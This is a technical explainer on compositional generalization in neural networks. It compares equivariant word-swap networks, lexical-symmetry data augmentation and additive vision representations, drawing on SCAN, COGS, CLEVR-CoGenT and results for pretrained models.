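In 2020, Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, proposed treating such recombination as equivariance. For Add Jump, the group consists of four shifts of the list walk, look, run, jump, with wraparound at the end. Each shift moves the actions WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP in the same way and leaves all other words and actions alone. Let g be the shift by three places, which turns "walk" into "jump". If the network f translates "walk twice" correctly, then

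f(jump twice) = f(g · walk twice) = g · f(walk twice) = g · (WALK WALK) = JUMP JUMP.

This doesn't require a single training example with "jump". The designer has already listed the verbs and the actions in matching order, so once "walk" goes with WALK, "jump" has to go with JUMP. (All 24 permutations of the verbs also form a group, but four shifts are enough to turn any verb into any other, and they need less computation.)

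The network uses group convolution, but it shifts the list of verbs instead of shifting and rotating an image. Suppose it has learned the weights 5, 2, 0 and 1 for walk, look, run and jump. A word's feature lists the weights the word gets under each of the four shifts, so the feature is (5, 1, 0, 2) for "walk" and (1, 0, 2, 5) for "jump". Both features have the same numbers in the same circular order, but they start at different places. The shifts don't affect "twice", so its feature is one number repeated four times.

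### Swapping each verb separately

In *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, White and Cotterell (2022) compared this network with one of their own. The table gives the percentage of test commands translated correctly.

| Network | Simple | Add Jump | Around Right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | 100 | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 |
| White and Cotterell | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.5 |

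Both networks failed on most of the longer commands. Swapping verbs never changes the number of words, so it can't turn a short command into a long one. An earlier system, which had an added memory and learned what operation each phrase stands for, scored 100% on all four tests, so the failure isn't inherent in the task.

White and Cotterell's network differs from the earlier one in how far it can generalize from one command. For example, "walk after run" means RUN WALK. A shift changes both verbs at once, so the orbit has only four commands: "walk after run", "look after jump", "run after walk" and "jump after look". The 16 commands of the form "verb after verb" therefore fall into four separate orbits.

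Their network splits the translation into two steps. An aligner determines which input word each action comes from, and a translator turns that one word into an action. The aligner receives only the type of each word, such as "verb after verb", so swapping verbs can't affect it. The translator is equivariant. For N input words, the probability of the action sequence y₁, y₂, … is a product with one factor for each action yₘ:

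Σ p(yₘ | word n) × p(yₘ comes from word n | types), summed over n from 1 to N.

When the aligner is certain, only one term of each sum remains, so each action depends on a single word. Changing one verb then changes only the actions that come from it, so the verbs can be swapped independently and the orbit grows from 4 to 4 × 4 = 16. White and Cotterell observed that early in training, 16 commands with the same pattern fell into four groups of four, with equal probabilities within each group. Later, all 16 had the same probability. Only the orbit of four is guaranteed from the start, because the larger one depends on the network learning the alignment.

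The smaller orbits are enough for Add Jump in principle, since each of the four includes at least two commands without "jump". They are not enough for Around Right, where the group swaps every left and right in a command together. This turns "walk around left after run around right" into "walk around right after run around left", and both commands contain "around right", the phrase missing from training. Swapping each occurrence independently can produce both from "walk around left after run around left", which does not contain that phrase. This may explain part of the difference between 92% and 100%, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

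White and Cotterell consider it a key limitation that the group must be specified in advance. Someone has to sort the words into types, which is easy for SCAN's tiny vocabulary but much harder for ordinary text.

### When a swap preserves meaning

In *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, Akyürek and Andreas (2022) worked out a condition under which swaps are safe, and used the swaps to augment data instead of building them into a network. Each data example is a list of symbols, which can include words, pieces of a logical formula and codes for parts of a picture. A lexicon gives each symbol a type and records which symbols have the same meaning, such as the word "green" and the image code for green.

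The assumption is that whether an example is valid depends only on the types of its symbols and on which of them match in meaning. Write T(x) for the types in an example x and E(x) for the table of matches. Validity is then

V(x) = C(T(x), E(x))

for some procedure C, which nobody needs to know. Let s swap two words of the same type everywhere, together with their meanings. This changes neither the types nor the table, so

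V(sx) = C(T(sx), E(sx)) = C(T(x), E(x)) = V(x).

A valid example therefore stays valid, but replacing one word with another in one direction only can make it invalid. Suppose a picture shows one green object and one yellow object, and the question is how many green objects there are.

| Change | Question | First object | Second object | Stored answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | How many green objects? | green | yellow | 1 | 1 |
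| Swap green and yellow | How many yellow objects? | yellow | green | 1 | 1 |
| Replace green with yellow | How many yellow objects? | yellow | yellow | 1 | 2 |

After the swap, the colour word still matches only the first object. After the replacement, it matches both, so the table of matches has changed and the stored answer is wrong. The replacement also has no inverse, because nothing in the new picture shows which object used to be green.

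Any task satisfies the assumption if every word has its own type, but then no words can be swapped, so the substantive claim is that two particular words share a type. Akyürek and Andreas inferred types from the data by grouping words that occur in the same contexts. They matched words to meanings with a statistical method that finds pairs that tend to occur together. For pictures, they first trained a network to turn each image into a 16 by 16 grid of codes, drawn from a set of 32. No person had to write the lexicon, but the proof applies only if the inferred lexicon is right.

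### Results and limits of word swaps

The method was tested on CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of questions about computer-drawn scenes. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, the two shapes exchange colour sets. If a training picture shows a blue cube and a red cylinder, swapping blue and red produces a red cube and a blue cylinder, both of which were held out of training.

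A transformer answered 73.3% of the test questions correctly without augmentation, 84.4% with one-way replacement and 85.9% with swaps. The best earlier system listed for comparison scored 78.8%. Swapping had its largest advantage over replacement on counting questions, the kind in the table (80.1% against 76.7%). The two did equally well on questions that ask for a property of an object. The proof covers only the validity of the new examples, not what a network learns from them, so the remaining errors don't contradict it.

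The other test, COGS, requires translating English sentences into logical formulas when words appear in new grammatical roles. Swapping words raised the accuracy of an ordinary recurrent network from 66% to 81%, and one-way replacement did equally well. This may be because swapping and replacing give the same result when a sentence contains only one of the two words. Specialised systems reached 98% and 99%.

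A swapped example can be valid but absurd. The method turned "The teacher hunted Emma" into "The bun hunted Emma" and paired the new sentence with the correct formula. This is harmless if the aim is to teach grammar, but such sentences differ from the ones people write.

The assumption fails when a word's contribution to a sentence depends on the words around it. "Bucket" and "basket" can be swapped in most sentences, but not in "he kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. Akyürek and Andreas also point out that their method only exchanges single symbols, so it can't create examples longer than those in training. If one image code stands for both a colour and a texture, a swap changes both together, so the new pictures still lack the combinations that would separate colour from texture.

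### Language models on the same tests

Most language models have no built-in word swaps and have had difficulty with tests like these. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), the transformers in the original COGS study scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentences but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations.

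Pretraining helps a good deal with new combinations but much less with longer sequences. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two small language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the training sets of several such tests. After ordinary training on correct answers, the models scored 81% and 82% on COGS. They scored 69% and 78% on a version of SCAN that tests new combinations with "turn left", but only 12% and 18% on SCAN's longer commands.

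Fu and Liu then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good whole answers. The best scores on the longer commands rose to 23% for both models, and the other scores rose by one to three points. Llama's answers to the longer commands had the right structure at 92% of positions, so most wrong answers were largely correct. With either kind of training, ten sampled answers included the correct one for about 24% of commands. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce occasionally.

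*COGITAO* (2025) tested larger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on puzzles that require applying several transformations to a grid. The models did reasonably well on familiar combinations and on new objects and grid sizes, but much worse on new combinations of transformations. They did better when the prompt used descriptive names for the transformations ("rotate90") than when it used arbitrary codes ("t1"). Stronger models have come out since, so these scores don't show what the best models can do now.

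Specialised methods have solved SCAN and COGS almost completely. But *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that they need either extra training data or drastic changes to the architecture, which nobody had shown to work at scale beyond these benchmarks.

### Adding one vector for each factor value

Suppose an encoder turns a picture of shape i and colour j into a list of numbers z(i, j), its code. The representation is additive if each shape has a vector uᵢ and each colour a vector vⱼ such that

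z(i, j) = uᵢ + vⱼ

for every combination. Three codes then determine a fourth:

z(i, 1) + z(1, j) − z(1, 1) = (uᵢ + v₁) + (u₁ + vⱼ) − (u₁ + v₁) = uᵢ + vⱼ = z(i, j).

For example, the code of a rubber teapot equals the code of a metal teapot, plus the code of a rubber spoon, minus the code of a metal spoon.

In an example with four shapes, four colours and only two numbers in each code, the seven combinations in the first row and first column of the shape-colour grid determine the other nine.

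| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (0, 5) | (5, 4) |
| Circle | (4, 3) | (6, 2) | (3, 6) | (8, 5) |
| Triangle | (2, 6) | (4, 5) | (1, 9) | (6, 8) |
| Star | (7, 1) | (9, 0) | (6, 4) | (11, 3) |

The blue circle, for instance, is (4, 3) + (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (6, 2). Changing red to blue adds (2, −1) in every row, so the shift doesn't depend on the shape. Subtracting (2, −1) undoes it. This shift is the missing map from one factor value to another, though it acts on codes, not pictures.

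A given colour change has the same shift for every shape, but different colour changes can have different shifts. For angles, the shifts have to differ, because four quarter turns lead back to the starting picture. Their shifts must therefore add up to zero, and four equal shifts can do that only if each is zero.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. If an encoder were exactly additive on *dSprites*, which has five factors, 109 of the 737,280 pictures would be enough: one starting picture, plus one for each remaining value of each factor (1 + 2 + 5 + 39 + 31 + 31).

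### Which combinations must training include?

Seven combinations are enough only if they connect all the values. Suppose the training data contain squares and circles only in red and blue, and triangles and stars only in green and yellow. Each value appears in two of the eight combinations, but the data don't determine the code of a green square. We could add any vector to the square and the circle and subtract it from red and blue, which would change the green square's code without changing the codes of the eight training combinations.

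Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) proved in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that two combinations for each value can be enough, however many values there are. Their proof uses combinations that form a ring. In the example, these are the red and blue squares, the blue and green circles, the green and yellow triangles, and the yellow and red stars. Any seven of these eight determine the grid. If the codes are additive, the eighth must agree with the others, so it can be used as a check.

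The proof also requires the value vectors to point in sufficiently different directions. If changing red to green shifted the code exactly as much as changing a square to a circle, a green square and a red circle would have the same code, and no classifier could tell them apart. When the directions are independent, some weighted sum of the code's numbers depends on colour but not on shape. A classifier based on such sums recognises each colour even on shapes that never had that colour in training. With four shapes and four colours, each code needs at least six numbers, so the two-number codes in the table would be too short.

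### Are real networks additive?

Additivity depends on the encoder and is easy to violate. For example, a code made of the raw pixels of flat drawings on a black background isn't additive. If it were, adding the red circle and the blue square and subtracting the red square would give a blue circle. Instead, only the overlap between the shapes is blue. The rest of the circle stays red, and the rest of the square becomes blue minus red, which isn't a colour. Swapping the red and blue brightness of each pixel still turns a red shape blue and vice versa, so a factor can have a simple symmetry in a representation that isn't additive.

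Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch to see when additive codes develop. When each factor had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the classifiers were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78% on unseen ones. In a similar test with even fewer combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% when the classifiers were trained on up to four times as many images of the same combinations. Training on more combinations did help, as it did for the image generators of Sethi and colleagues.

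The score R² measures additivity as the share of the variation in the codes that a sum of value vectors can account for, so a score of 1 means the codes are perfectly additive. When training covered between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the remaining combinations was 60% to 80%. R² rose above 0.8 only when training covered more than three quarters, and accuracy on unseen combinations then exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. This limits the practical value of the proof for networks trained from scratch. Two combinations for each value are enough once the codes are additive, but these networks needed most of the combinations to develop such codes.

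A pretrained network might already have additive codes. Uselis and colleagues computed a vector for each factor value in several pretrained networks, using two combinations per value, then used the vectors to classify the unseen combinations. For some factors, such as colour and background, the best networks were right more than 90% of the time. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but no network was reliable on every factor.

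In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) measured additivity in more networks from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Counting only the parts of the codes that classifiers use to identify the factors, they report R² scores of 0.4 to 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. So a sum of value vectors accounts for about half of the relevant variation. Networks with higher scores were also more accurate on unseen combinations, although this correlation doesn't prove that additivity was the cause.

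They also proved that additivity is necessary under strict conditions. Each factor has two values, the encoder is fixed, and a linear classifier for each factor is trained on some of the combinations. Whichever permitted set of combinations is used for training, the classifiers must be right on all combinations and assign exactly the same probabilities. One permitted set is a starting combination plus, for each factor, one that differs from it only in that factor. Under these conditions, the codes must be additive, and the shifts for different factors must be at right angles to each other. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation. A classifier can be right about every combination without meeting this requirement, so imperfect additivity doesn't rule out good accuracy.

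### What each assumption takes for granted

A network with built-in symmetry under word swaps can generalize from a single example. Suppose a network translates phrases such as "red square" and is equivariant to separate shifts of the four colour words and the four shape words. If it translates "red square" correctly, it translates all 16 phrases correctly, whereas an additive representation needs seven examples. The six extra examples make up for knowledge that the designer built into the equivariant network, namely which words have the same type and which meaning belongs to each. The equivariant network can therefore translate a word that never occurs in training. An additive representation gets its vectors from data, so every colour and every shape has to occur in training at least once.

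The two assumptions also fail on different inputs. "Walk after run" and "run after walk" contain the same words, so a code that adds one vector per word represents them identically. A network with verb-swap symmetry can still tell them apart, because the swaps don't change the word order. An additive code would need separate factors for the first and second verbs. The same problem arises in pictures, where a cat on a person and a person on a cat contain the same two things. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of factor values doesn't capture such relations.

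A wrong swap is usually easier to notice than a failure of additivity. Anyone who speaks the language can read "he kicked the basket" and see that the meaning has changed, but an encoder's codes mean nothing to a reader. Testing additivity takes at least one combination beyond the seven used in training, because an additive grid fits any seven codes in the first row and first column. If the encoder gives the blue circle the predicted code, (6, 2), additivity holds for that combination, but the codes of the other eight could still differ from the prediction.
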